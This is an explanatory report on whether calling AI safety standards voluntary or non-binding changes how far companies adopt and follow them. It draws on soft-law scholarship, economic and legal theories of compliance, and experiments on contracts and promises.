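# Does Calling a Norm Non-Binding Weaken Compliance with AI Safety Standards?

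## What it means to say that a norm is not binding

AI safety standards are written rules and recommendations for building, testing and releasing AI systems without causing serious harm. They are issued by governments, technical standards bodies, international organisations and, for their own models, AI companies. Many state that they are voluntary or create no legal obligation. Does that statement change who adopts a standard and how well they follow it? International lawyers and regulation scholars have long studied the same question in treaties, bank guidance and industry codes, and much of the evidence comes from those fields.

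Official texts differ in how they say that a norm is not binding. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission calls its code (the GPAI Code) a "voluntary tool" for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its questions and answers on the code add that the code "does not impose obligations". The executive summary of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a general guide to managing the risks of AI systems from NIST, the US federal standards agency, also describes the framework as voluntary. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told several agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also says that it does not authorize any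 "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### Three meanings of one word

"Non-binding" and "voluntary" run together three separate facts about a norm.

In one sense, a norm is non-binding if parties are free to join it or refuse. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter of the GPAI Code, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Strictly, *voluntary* means only this freedom. Many commitments are voluntary to enter but binding afterwards, such as a bank loan.

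In its proper sense, *non-binding* means that a norm creates no legal duty for those it addresses. A norm's *legal status* is whether it creates such a duty. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) treat obligation as a scale that runs from unconditional duties, through escape clauses and exhortation, down to an explicit denial of any intent to create law. Their best-known example of the lowest grade is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation whose parties ruled out registering it with the UN as a treaty. Unlike under a binding treaty, a state could not make legal claims or seek legal remedies under the accord. It could only apply political pressure and argue that another state ought to keep its word.

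Whether a norm is binding is also separate from its *enforcement*, meaning detection and penalties. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission scheduled fines only from 2 August 2026, so for a year providers faced no fine for neglecting a legal duty.

Nearly every combination of the three occurs in practice. In 2023 and 2024 the Biden White House secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up penalties or monitoring for them. US bank regulators, by contrast, address their guidance to banks that have not signed up to it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued jointly in April 2026, concerns losses from faulty quantitative models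 and has an unusually strong disclaimer: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The White House's 2026 framework is harder to classify. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that companies face consequences for refusing.

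| Free to join? | Legal duty? | Enforcement? | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | White House AI commitments, 2023–24 | Wang and colleagues |
| Yes | No | Arguably | White House framework for frontier models, 2026 | Center for American Progress |
| Yes | Yes | Little | Treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Abbott and colleagues |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | World Trade Organization's intellectual-property agreement | Abbott and colleagues |
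| No | No | No | US guidance on banks' models, 2026 | Federal Reserve |
| No | Yes | Not yet | AI Act duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 to August 2026 | European Commission |
| No | Yes | Yes | The same duties from August 2026 | European Commission |

The combination missing from the table is a text that nobody can opt out of, that creates no duty, and that officials punish people for ignoring anyway. The bank regulators' disclaimer is a promise not to behave like that. A footnote keeps one door open, since regulators may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of models. A bank therefore risks nothing by departing from the guidance as such, though it may risk a good deal by managing its models badly. (The guidance leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope.)

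Lawyers call many of these texts *soft law*, though the Peace Palace Library in The Hague notes that there is little agreement on what the term means. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, count an arrangement as soft if it is weak in obligation, in precision or in the powers it gives to third parties, so a vague treaty is soft law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, keep closer to the more common usage, which depends on whether the rule is legally binding. This report uses the term in the narrower sense, to mean written norms from states, agencies or international bodies that guide conduct without being legally binding. The broader sense would mix the effect of a norm's status with the effect of its vagueness.

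### Stated status and legal status

A norm's *stated status* is its legal status as described to its audience, either in the norm itself or by the body that issues it. A *disclaimer* is a sentence stating explicitly that a text creates no legal obligation. Stated status may be wrong, incomplete or confusing. For example, the European Commission has answered that the GPAI Code imposes no obligations, but in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) it says that a signature signals "intent to adhere" and that the signatory needs enough authority "to bind the provider". A company lawyer who read both pages might reasonably wonder how much the signature commits the company to.

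Later events can also undermine a statement that a norm is non-binding. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the White House order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

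The inference is plausible but not certain. The administration reportedly finished the framework only in August, so the June controls cannot have punished anyone for declining to join it. Other companies could still have learned from the controls what might happen if they refused. Outsiders cannot compare the label with the terms either, because the administration had still not released the framework in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which is by the same author as the think tank's article. The episode does illustrate that a disclaimer affects conduct through what its readers believe, and that they also base those beliefs on other evidence.

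### Adoption, compliance and effect

*Adoption* is signing, endorsing or declaring that one follows a norm. *Compliance* is doing what the norm requires, whether or not one has adopted it. One can easily adopt a norm without fully complying with it. In the GPAI Code's first year, for example, the Commission was prepared to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments.

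Wang and colleagues studied 16 companies that had adopted the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met each indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores measure published evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly.

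Even a perfect measure of compliance would not capture a norm's *effect on conduct*, which is the difference between what a company does and what it would have done without the norm. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports after making commitments, partly to clarify this difference. The effect depends heavily on the norm's *depth*, or how far it requires its addressees to go beyond what they would do anyway. If a standard describes what every large developer already does, they will all comply with it without changing their conduct.

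A norm's depth and its legal status vary independently. The UN climate convention of the early 1990s is a binding treaty, but Abbott and colleagues use it to show how drafters soften a duty, since it lets the parties consider their national priorities and circumstances before acting on emissions. Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development from the same period, is not binding but sets out detailed norms on many issues.

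### The comparison that would answer the question

To isolate the effect of calling a norm binding or non-binding, a researcher would give one audience the same text, with the same monitoring and penalties. The researcher would tell a random half that the text is binding and the other half that it is not, then measure compliance across everyone in each half, including those who refuse to adopt the text.

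Counting everyone matters because a disclaimer could push adoption and compliance in opposite directions. Let *a* be the share of companies that adopt, *c* the rate of compliance among adopters and *d* the rate among the rest. Overall compliance is then

*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

Suppose that no company complies without adopting the standard, so *d* is zero. If 40% of companies sign a binding version and 90% of those comply, overall compliance is 36%. If 80% sign a non-binding version and 60% of those comply, overall compliance is 48%. The non-binding version leads to more compliance overall, even though a smaller share of its signatories comply. Different numbers could reverse this result, so the question needs data.

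Such a test is possible in principle because, as Abbott and colleagues observe, an explicitly non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. They leave to further research whether the difference in status would change practice, though they take the care with which states word their agreements as a sign that states believe it does. That care is evidence about what negotiators believe, and negotiators may also prefer a non-binding text for other reasons, such as avoiding a ratification vote at home.

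Real cases rarely come close to the ideal, because content, penalties and membership tend to change along with the label. The bank guidance of April 2026 is typical. It replaced guidance from 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the older text had no comparable promise to withhold criticism. The agencies also revised the principles and aimed the new version mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. If banks now manage their models differently, the disclaimer is only one of several possible causes.

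President Carter signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, in 1979. The Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not seek ratification, but Reagan undertook to abide by the terms as long as the Soviet Union did. Guzman and Meyer report that both sides did so for several years, so a text without binding force can guide conduct on a very serious matter. The wording was the same as it would have been in a binding treaty, but the case can't show what binding force would have added, because the treaty never entered into force. The threat of reciprocal violation also gave each side a reason to comply whatever the legal position.

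Differences in membership cause the most trouble when comparing compliance rates. A *selection effect* is a difference in compliance that arises because different actors join, not because the norm changed what they do. Imagine ten AI companies, four of which already test their models for dangerous capabilities. A voluntary testing norm attracts those four, and compliance among its members is 100%. Later, a law requires all ten to test, and three more companies start, so compliance with the law is 70%. The voluntary norm has the higher compliance rate, although only the law changed any company's behaviour.

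The White House scores are consistent with this. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones. Perhaps the companies with established safety teams signed first. Earlier signatories also had more time to act, and some commitments suited them better. Wang and colleagues doubt, for example, that it made sense to ask companies that mostly do not develop models to strengthen security around model weights. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

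### How a non-binding text acquires legal force

A text that creates no duty of its own can still matter in court. Guzman and Meyer give the example of US congressional committee reports on bills. Nobody regards them as law, but judges routinely consult them to interpret statutes. For safety standards, four other ways a text can have legal effect are more important, and a disclaimer does not reliably prevent any of them.

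In a negligence case, the court must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. Common-law courts commonly accept industry standards, even voluntary ones, as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they do not treat the standards as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking working radio receivers, although neither statute nor general trade custom required them. A plaintiff could likewise use a widely used testing standard as evidence against an AI developer that ignored it. Following the standard would help a developer's case but would not guarantee that the court finds in its favor.

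A contract can make a voluntary framework binding more directly. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can require the supplier to follow the NIST framework, and a supplier that departs from it then breaches the contract. The supplier owes this duty only to the hospital, and the framework remains voluntary for everyone else, as NIST describes it.

A company can break the law on deception by misstating its own practice, even if the practice is voluntary. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has authority over deceptive business conduct, acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary programme for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that announces a safety policy and does something else, so publicly adopting a voluntary norm can carry a legal risk that complying without an announcement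 avoids.

Legislators can also refer to a voluntary standard in a statute. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they discovered and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or a recognised equivalent. The framework stayed optional, but a company that followed neither it nor an equivalent could not use this defence. The GPAI Code has a related function under the EU AI Act, because signatories can demonstrate compliance by adhering to it.

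*Hardening* is when a voluntary norm becomes legally binding or gains legal consequences. In international law, this can happen when states write the norm into a treaty, or more slowly as it becomes part of customary law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, later put many of the same rights into a binding treaty, and a number of countries wrote the Declaration into their constitutions. A researcher could compare respect for those rights in 1955 and 1995 to study much the same norms under a different legal status, but four decades of other political change could also explain any difference.

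## What theories of compliance predict

Whether calling a standard non-binding weakens compliance depends on why companies follow standards. Economists, legal philosophers and scholars of international relations explain this differently, and under some of their explanations the label hardly matters.

### Costs, benefits and penalties

In the economic account, a company complies with a norm if complying costs less than it is worth. Let *c* be the cost of complying and *v* its intrinsic value to the company, such as the accidents it prevents. Let *r* be its value for the company's reputation, *p* the probability that a regulator catches and penalises a company that does not comply, and *F* the size of the penalty. The company complies when

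*c* < *v* + *r* + *pF*

The last term comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work, in which law influences self-interested people only through the probability and severity of sanctions. Behavioural economists later added social recognition and living up to one's own moral standards to the list of things people want, as Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill recount in *Norms as obligations* (2025).

A non-binding label removes the legal penalty, so the expected fine, *pF*, falls to zero. Suppose a round of safety testing costs a developer $10 million, and is worth $4 million in itself and $3 million in reputation. If the law requires the testing, and a company that skips it has a 20% chance of a $20 million fine, the expected fine is $4 million. Avoiding that fine brings the total benefit of testing to $11 million, which exceeds the cost, so the company tests. Without the legal duty, the benefit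 is only $7 million and the company skips the testing.

Now suppose the regulator has so few inspectors that *p* is 1%. The expected fine is then only $200,000, so the right-hand side is $7.2 million with the legal duty and $7 million without it, and the company skips the tests either way. The label changes the decision only for companies whose costs lie between *v* + *r* and *v* + *r* + *pF*. If developers' costs are spread evenly from zero to $20 million and the developers are otherwise alike, that band contains 20% of them when *p* is 20% and 1% when *p* is 1%.

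This calculation assumes that calling a norm non-binding doesn't change the reputational cost of ignoring it, which is doubtful. A newspaper can report that a company broke the law only if the norm was legally binding. Suppose skipping a test would cost the developer $7 million in reputation if the test were legally required, but $3 million if it were not. The developer would then run the required test even with no inspectors, and a disclaimer would change its decision.

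Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, start from evidence that surprisingly many firms comply with pollution standards although the expected penalties are low. One explanation would be that *v* and *r* are large, in which case a disclaimer would do little harm. Livernois and McKenna instead add a self-reporting requirement to the standard model and find that, under plausible conditions, lower fines lead to higher compliance. If the reporting requirement is what matters, a disclaimer that covers the whole text could weaken compliance even where fines are trivial, because it makes the reporting optional too.

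### Obligation

Many legal philosophers think that the economic account misdescribes how people treat law. A chess player does not usually weigh the advantages and disadvantages of an illegal move. Hoeft and colleagues summarise Joseph Raz's precise version of this idea. In Raz's account, people weigh ordinary reasons for and against an action, but a legal norm is a reason of a different order, because it concerns which of those ordinary reasons a person may act on. Raz called such a reason *exclusionary*. Someone who accepts the authority behind the norm stops weighing and does what it requires. Raz justified this by arguing that people often weigh badly or fail to coordinate, and that a legitimate authority can do the weighing for them.

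A company that treats law this way does not calculate the inequality, at least in ordinary circumstances. Hoeft and colleagues infer that a fine should produce more compliance than a tax, because only the fine creates an obligation. In the bare deterrence model, a fine and a tax that cost a company the same have the same effect.

On Raz's account, a disclaimer lets ordinary reasons count again in the decision to comply. A legal department that treats a binding rule as settled will send a voluntary one to managers, who will ask what it costs. Compliance should therefore fall even if *p* was always close to zero, which is the case where Raz's account and the deterrence account disagree most.

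The fall in compliance might still be small. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, thought many people are puzzled rather than bad or saintly, and would arrange their affairs properly if somebody told them how. Clear advice serves such people about as well as a command. Developers who are unsure how to test a model for dangerous capabilities may be in a similar position. Raz allowed that a rule of thumb can be an exclusionary reason for someone acting under uncertainty. Hoeft and colleagues tested his account using a "norm" that was only a request from the experimenters, with a reminder that participants were free to refuse. It still made participants less likely to look up how their choice would affect another person.

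### Coordination

Some norms work without any sense of duty. In a pure coordination problem, everyone wants to do what the others do, and nobody much minds what that is. Suppose two AI companies want to exchange reports of dangerous incidents, and each has to choose a format. In each cell below, company A's payoff comes first.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
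| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that neither company gains by switching alone. Their only difficulty is predicting which format the other will pick. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people solve such problems by looking for an option that stands out, which he called a *focal point*. He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City without arranging it in advance. Over half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

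McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argues that law can make an option stand out, and that the state can do this by "merely recommending" it. He cites an experiment in which a suggestion from the experimenters raised coordination from 40% to 98%. The source of the suggestion needs no special standing, as in Schelling's example of a department store sign suggesting that people who lose each other meet at the information booth. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* also describes an effect that depends on neither legitimacy nor legal sanctions. Calling a norm about formats or definitions non-binding should therefore not weaken compliance. Guzman and Meyer reach the same conclusion about states, and add that soft law may be the sensible choice in these cases because it can be easier to produce.

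Much of AI safety is harder than this because the safe option has a drawback. Suppose testing delays a product. Each company would be happy to test if the other did, but neither wants to be the only one delayed.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together. It has two equilibria, one in which both companies test and one in which both skip. If A believes that B will test with probability *q*, testing is worth 4*q* to A and skipping is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A tests only if *q* is above two-thirds. A recommendation could raise *q* above that threshold, but a disclaimer could lower it, since each company reads that the other is free to ignore the text. If *q* drops from 80% to 60%, A stops testing, even though it never feared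 a penalty.

Recommendations stop working if a company that skips testing while its rival tests gets 5 instead of 3, because it then does better by skipping whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and McAdams accepts that solving it requires a change in the payoffs. Whether recommendations can work therefore depends largely on whether AI developers would really prefer a world in which everyone tests to one in which only their rivals do. In intermediate cases, the parties want different outcomes but share an interest in avoiding a collision. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found that a message alone could influence players' choices in a game of that kind, even when a random mechanical process had selected the message.

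### When a demand reduces willing cooperation

In all the accounts so far, making a norm binding either increases compliance or leaves it unchanged. Two other theories allow for a decrease. *Reactance*, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the urge to restore a threatened freedom. People may resist an order that they would have followed as a suggestion. *Crowding out* is the loss of a person's own motivation when an outside demand or incentive takes its place. An engineer who used to probe a model for days because she worried about it may do only what the checklist requires once a regulator imposes one.

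Both effects reduce *v*. Suppose testing costs a developer $10 million and is worth $8 million in itself (*v*) and $3 million in reputation. The developer tests voluntarily because the total benefit of $11 million exceeds the cost. If a legal requirement cuts *v* to $5 million and the expected fine (*pF*) is $1 million, the total incentive falls to $9 million and the developer stops testing. With an expected fine of $4 million, the total is $12 million and the developer tests. If the reputational value stays the same, a legal duty weakens the incentive to comply whenever it reduces *v* by more than *pF*. A weakly enforced mandate can therefore produce less compliance than either a voluntary norm or a strictly enforced law.

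Reputation may also change. Hoeft and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which official sanctions displaced the punishments that people impose on each other, and another in which a legal frame made those informal punishments more effective. The inequality adds its terms as though they were independent, which these results give reason to doubt. New Rambler Review's *Compliance on the Cheap*, a review of McAdams's later book, raises a similar issue about how fear of penalties, belief in the state's legitimacy and coordination interact.

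Reactance theory describes individuals, and a board approving a compliance budget probably feels little reactance. Crowding out seems more plausible for the staff who do the safety work, particularly if much of that work goes beyond what a rule could specify.

### Why anyone would choose a non-binding form

States negotiating an agreement choose its legal form, and others can learn from that choice. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that treaties make promises more credible because states stake their national reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements have a more ambiguous status, which is often why states want them. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with an informal agreement.

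Making a commitment binding can work as a *costly signal*. Guzman and Meyer mention that a government can show how much it values cooperation by putting an agreement through a burdensome ratification. Such a signal is informative only if it burdens insincere parties more than sincere ones. A company that intends to keep a safety promise loses little by making it enforceable, while a company that expects to break it would face penalties. So if a company could sign a binding version and picks the non-binding one, others have some reason to doubt its sincerity. If only a non-binding version exists, they learn much less from its signature.

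Signalling can also leave parties worse off. Writing about contracts, Gamage and Kedem point out that a person may reluctantly make a promise enforceable to prove sincerity, and that others may then feel forced to do the same. Binding promises could become normal among parties who would all have preferred informal ones.

Guzman and Meyer are more interested in why states so often give up the extra credibility. They agree that binding law has more "compliance pull", other things being equal, because violating it has worse consequences. They question some theorists' claim that states choose soft law because they dislike risk, since an agreement that is easy for one state to leave is also easy for its partners to leave, so the overall risk may well rise.

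Their own explanation starts with how penalties differ between contracts and treaties. When a supplier breaks a contract and pays damages, the buyer gains what the supplier loses. When a state retaliates against a treaty violation, both sides usually lose, and when the violator's reputation suffers, nobody gains a matching amount. Suppose a violation does 10 units of harm. Under an informal agreement, it has a 30% chance of happening and the penalties destroy 5 more units, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. Under a treaty, it has a 20% chance of happening and the penalties destroy 20 more units, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6. In this example, the states are better off with the informal agreement, even though they break it more often.

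That argument is weaker for domestic AI regulation, because a fine mostly transfers money from the company to the government. Another of their arguments applies better. When states are unsure whether today's rule will still be desirable later, soft law lets some of them abandon it with little penalty and bring the others along without formal renegotiation. But the same leniency also helps states that want to cheat. Developers and regulators face a similar choice, because a standard for testing AI models is likely to need frequent revision.

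### Form, depth and participation

A norm's legal form also affects what its drafters can put into it. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates whether an agreement is binding from how much it demands and from how it provides for monitoring and sanctions. States can trade one of these for another. Guzman and Meyer report, and share, Raustiala's view that a state that accepts a non-binding form should be able to get stronger substantive commitments in return, so non-binding texts should demand more than binding ones and will often change conduct more. Abbott and Snidal likewise count easier compromise among soft law's advantages.

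Parties that make deeper commitments may not carry them out. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply to scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that punishment is mostly irrelevant. They compare these scholars to a school board member who learns that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what to agree to, so a high rate of compliance may only reflect shallow promises.

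They support this with a model of two states that would each charge 100% tariffs if they did not cooperate. If the states agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the treaty, so the punishment has to grow too. In their example, even the threat of ending cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

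The argument limits what one can learn from SALT II, the arms treaty that both superpowers followed for years without ratifying it. Downs and colleagues note that its terms let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40% between signing and 1985. Such terms were not very demanding. They concede that some later arms agreements required deep cuts without strong enforcement, but those cuts were measured from a baseline set by the arms production of a Soviet system that no longer existed.

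Their model is about enforcement, though, and does not directly address legal status. A demanding voluntary norm could survive if companies monitored each other closely and retaliated against violators, and an equally demanding statute could fail for lack of inspectors.

Depth may also discourage participation. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on participation. Financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased it. Helping small developers comply might therefore bring more AI companies into a standard than removing enforcement would. The study covers only treaties, so it cannot show what effect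 a non-binding label would have, and it leaves out problems on which negotiators never reached a treaty. Bernauer and colleagues also cite a formal model by Gilligan (2004) in which depth reduces participation only if all members must set their policy at the same level. The trade-off disappears when members choose their own levels, as AI companies do when each writes its own safety policy.

For a common standard, total safety effort depends on depth as well as on adoption and compliance:

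extra effort = number of members × rate of compliance × depth

Suppose there are 20 developers, and the standard requires each one that joins to do 10 person-months of testing it would not otherwise have done. If the standard is binding, 6 developers join and on average 95% of them comply, which produces 57 extra person-months of testing. If it is non-binding, 15 join and only 60% comply, but the total is 90 person-months.

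The voluntary version could easily lose its advantage. With 15 members, it needs a compliance rate above 38% to beat the binding version, and at 30% it produces only 45 person-months. A selection effect would also eliminate the advantage if the nine additional members were already doing all the required testing. They would add nothing, and the other six, at 60% compliance, would contribute only 36 person-months.

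A statute that binds all 20 developers removes the trade-off, because none can decline to join and calling it voluntary could not attract any more. If it requires 10 person-months from each developer, 70% compliance produces 140. But its depth is still open to bargaining, and companies that cannot stay out of a rule have more reason to argue for removing measures before it becomes law. If they reduce the requirement to 4 person-months each, the statute produces only 56, well below the voluntary standard's 90.

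The table compares a non-binding text with a binding version.

| Theory | Adoption | Compliance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Higher, because joining brings no risk of a fine | Lower if enforcement would have been real; much the same if *p* was near zero, unless reputation changes | Deeper texts are easier to accept, because breaking them costs less |
| Obligation | Higher among companies that take legal duties seriously | Lower, even where *p* was near zero | No clear prediction |
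| Coordination | Little change | Unchanged for formats and definitions; lower where companies test only if they expect rivals to | No clear prediction |
| Reactance and crowding out | Higher | Higher if the binding version would have been weakly enforced | More effort beyond the letter of the text |
| Costly signalling | Higher, with more insincere members | Lower among members | No clear prediction |
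| Trading form for substance | Higher for a text of the same depth | Lower per member for the same text, though total effort may rise | Deeper on paper |
| Enforcement limits depth | Depends on what the text requires | High only if the text is shallow or something other than law enforces it | Shallow in practice without enforcement |

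## Experiments that vary whether an agreement or rule is binding

The theories differ most on norms that nobody enforces, where a non-binding label could reduce compliance, increase it or make no difference. Experimenters can test this by randomly telling some people that an agreement is binding and others that it is not. Most participants have been members of the public who answered online questionnaires or played games for a few dollars.

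### A disclaimer that increased promise-keeping

The closest test comes from contract law. Common-law courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in exchange, called *consideration*. Many US contracts therefore include a *recital*, a sentence stating that consideration was given. In 1941 the legal scholar Lon Fuller argued that going through such formalities also affects people's behaviour by making them feel more committed. Some business documents instead include a "no contract" clause stating that the parties are not bound.

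For *Contract Consideration and Behavior* (2017), Hoffman and Eigen paid about 2,000 people online to divide a sum of money between two third parties. One group saw a recital when they agreed to the split. A second group saw a recital and received an extra $0.25 to $1. A third group acknowledged that they were not forming a contract, and a control group read nothing about contracts. Everyone could then back out and take some of the money for themselves. They were anonymous and faced no legal sanction for doing so.

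Most people kept to the original split. Both those who had acknowledged the disclaimer and those who had received the small payment were less likely to back out than the control group. The recital alone made no significant difference. Temple Law School's *A Fuller Understanding of Contractual Commitment*, Hoffman's account of an early draft, calls the disclaimer result perverse, which it is if people keep their word because they are legally obliged to.

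Of the participants aged 18 to 24, 54% backed out, compared with 22% of those aged 55 to 64. Random assignment prevents the age difference from distorting the comparison between experimental groups, but the overall rate of promise-keeping still depends heavily on who takes part.

A disclaimer may help because legal language makes people think about a promise as a business matter, and the disclaimer removes that way of thinking. An earlier experiment gives this some support. In *An Experimental Test of the Effectiveness of Terms & Conditions*, Eigen offered 907 people $1 or $2 to answer a six-question poll in the week before the 2012 US presidential election. Participants appeared to be able to repeat the poll every half-minute for more money, but the software tracked them and stopped them after the fourth attempt.

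All but a control group learned that they could get away with repeating the poll. Some then ticked a box promising not to, and others ticked a box consenting to terms and conditions that forbade it. The remaining groups read a plain request not to repeat the poll, a statement that the researchers trusted them, or a warning that repeating it was fraud. The terms and conditions worked worst. People who agreed to them were significantly more likely to repeat the poll than people in the promise, trust or control groups, and did no better than people who read the fraud warning.

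People who made the commitment in legal form cheated more than those who made the same commitment as a personal promise. This comparison is the most informative, because both groups knew they could cheat and both ticked a box. The control group also behaved better than the legal-form group, but this is less surprising because it did not get the hint about cheating.

This explanation only partly fits Hoffman and Eigen's results. Their control group read nothing about contracts, yet its members also backed out more often than people who saw the disclaimer. The explanation works only if the control group assumed they had made a contract anyway. That is possible, since the researchers were paying them for a task, but ordinary people often think a contract forms later than it legally does. In *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) asked 100 people about two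 friends who agree by email on the sale of a car. Most thought that no binding contract existed until the buyer paid, although legally it existed once the seller accepted the offer.

The disclaimer may instead have signalled trust, because someone who deals with you after telling you that you are not legally bound is relying on your word. In Eigen's poll, the statement of trust was the most effective message. If trust is what matters, the source of the disclaimer matters too. In Hoffman and Eigen's experiment, the researchers wrote the disclaimer and participants merely acknowledged it. A government agency that calls its safety framework voluntary is in a similar position to the researchers. The experiment did not test what happens when people disclaim their own promises, as an AI company does when it writes into its safety policy that the policy creates no obligations.

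The disclaimer may also have simply drawn attention to the commitment. Participants who had to acknowledge an odd sentence just before a temptation could have guessed that the researchers were studying honesty. Researchers could test this explanation by having some participants acknowledge an equally odd but irrelevant sentence. Extra legal text alone cannot explain the result, because the recital also added legal text and had no effect. Reactance is a weaker explanation, since nobody in the control group received an order that they could resist.

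Because the finding has several possible explanations and little money was at stake, it is stronger evidence that a disclaimer need not weaken an unenforced promise than that disclaimers generally strengthen promises.

### Being told that a contract exists

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman also ran an experiment that points the other way. They asked 296 people to imagine buying car insurance from a local agent for $77 a month. Half read that they were now under contract but could cancel within three days at no cost. The other half read that the contract would take effect after three days, and that until then they were insured and could cancel at no cost. The practical position was the same in both versions. Each version ended with a reminder of whether the reader was under contract.

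Participants then learned that a rival insurer was offering discounts. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), people under contract rated their likelihood of calling the rival at 4.2 on average, compared with 5.1 for people who were not. For switching to save $7 a month, the averages were 3.9 and 4.5. The gaps are about half a standard deviation for calling and a third for switching, which are moderate effects for a change that didn't affect anyone's costs. People under contract also wanted a larger saving before they would switch, about $13 a month instead of $10. This result is less certain, because one in ten participants gave a price above what they were already paying, and the difference is significant only after some correction for those answers.

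The study replicated one in Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan's *The Psychology of Contract Precautions* (2013), which used law students and a car lease. Getting a similar result with a different audience and product makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, the customer in the insurance story signs in the contract version and "agrees" in the other, so some of the extra loyalty to Anderson could come from the signature rather than the legal label. Signing strongly affects how people see an agreement. In the survey about contract formation, most people thought that a homeowner who signed a builder's paperwork alone at night had made a contract even before telling the builder.

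A contract label increased commitment in one experiment and a disclaimer increased it in the other, probably because the two studies changed different things. Everyone in Hoffman and Eigen's experiment had already committed to a split, so the disclaimer removed the contract but left the promise. In the insurance study, a customer whose contract has not yet started has promised Anderson much less, so readers learn from the label whether they have made a full commitment at all.

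If that is right, the label "non-binding" should weaken compliance with a code that companies sign less than compliance with guidance that an agency addresses to everyone, because a company that signs a voluntary code has still promised to follow it. A company that only receives voluntary guidance has made no such promise, and it can see from the disclaimer that it has no obligation to comply.

Another study by Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman supports this emphasis on the promise. About 300 people imagined trying to buy a used Mazda from a dealer for $15,000 and then finding a nearly identical car elsewhere for $14,750. Each person read about only one stage of the purchase. In every version, buyers could return the car for a full refund within three days of signing.

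| Stage reached | Would switch, or unsure | Wrongness of backing out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Left a voicemail asking about the car | 88.3% | 1.5 |
| Emailed an offer | 80.8% | 2.0 |
| Dealer accepted the offer | 60.8% | 2.1 |
| Signed and paid | 42.8% | 2.9 |

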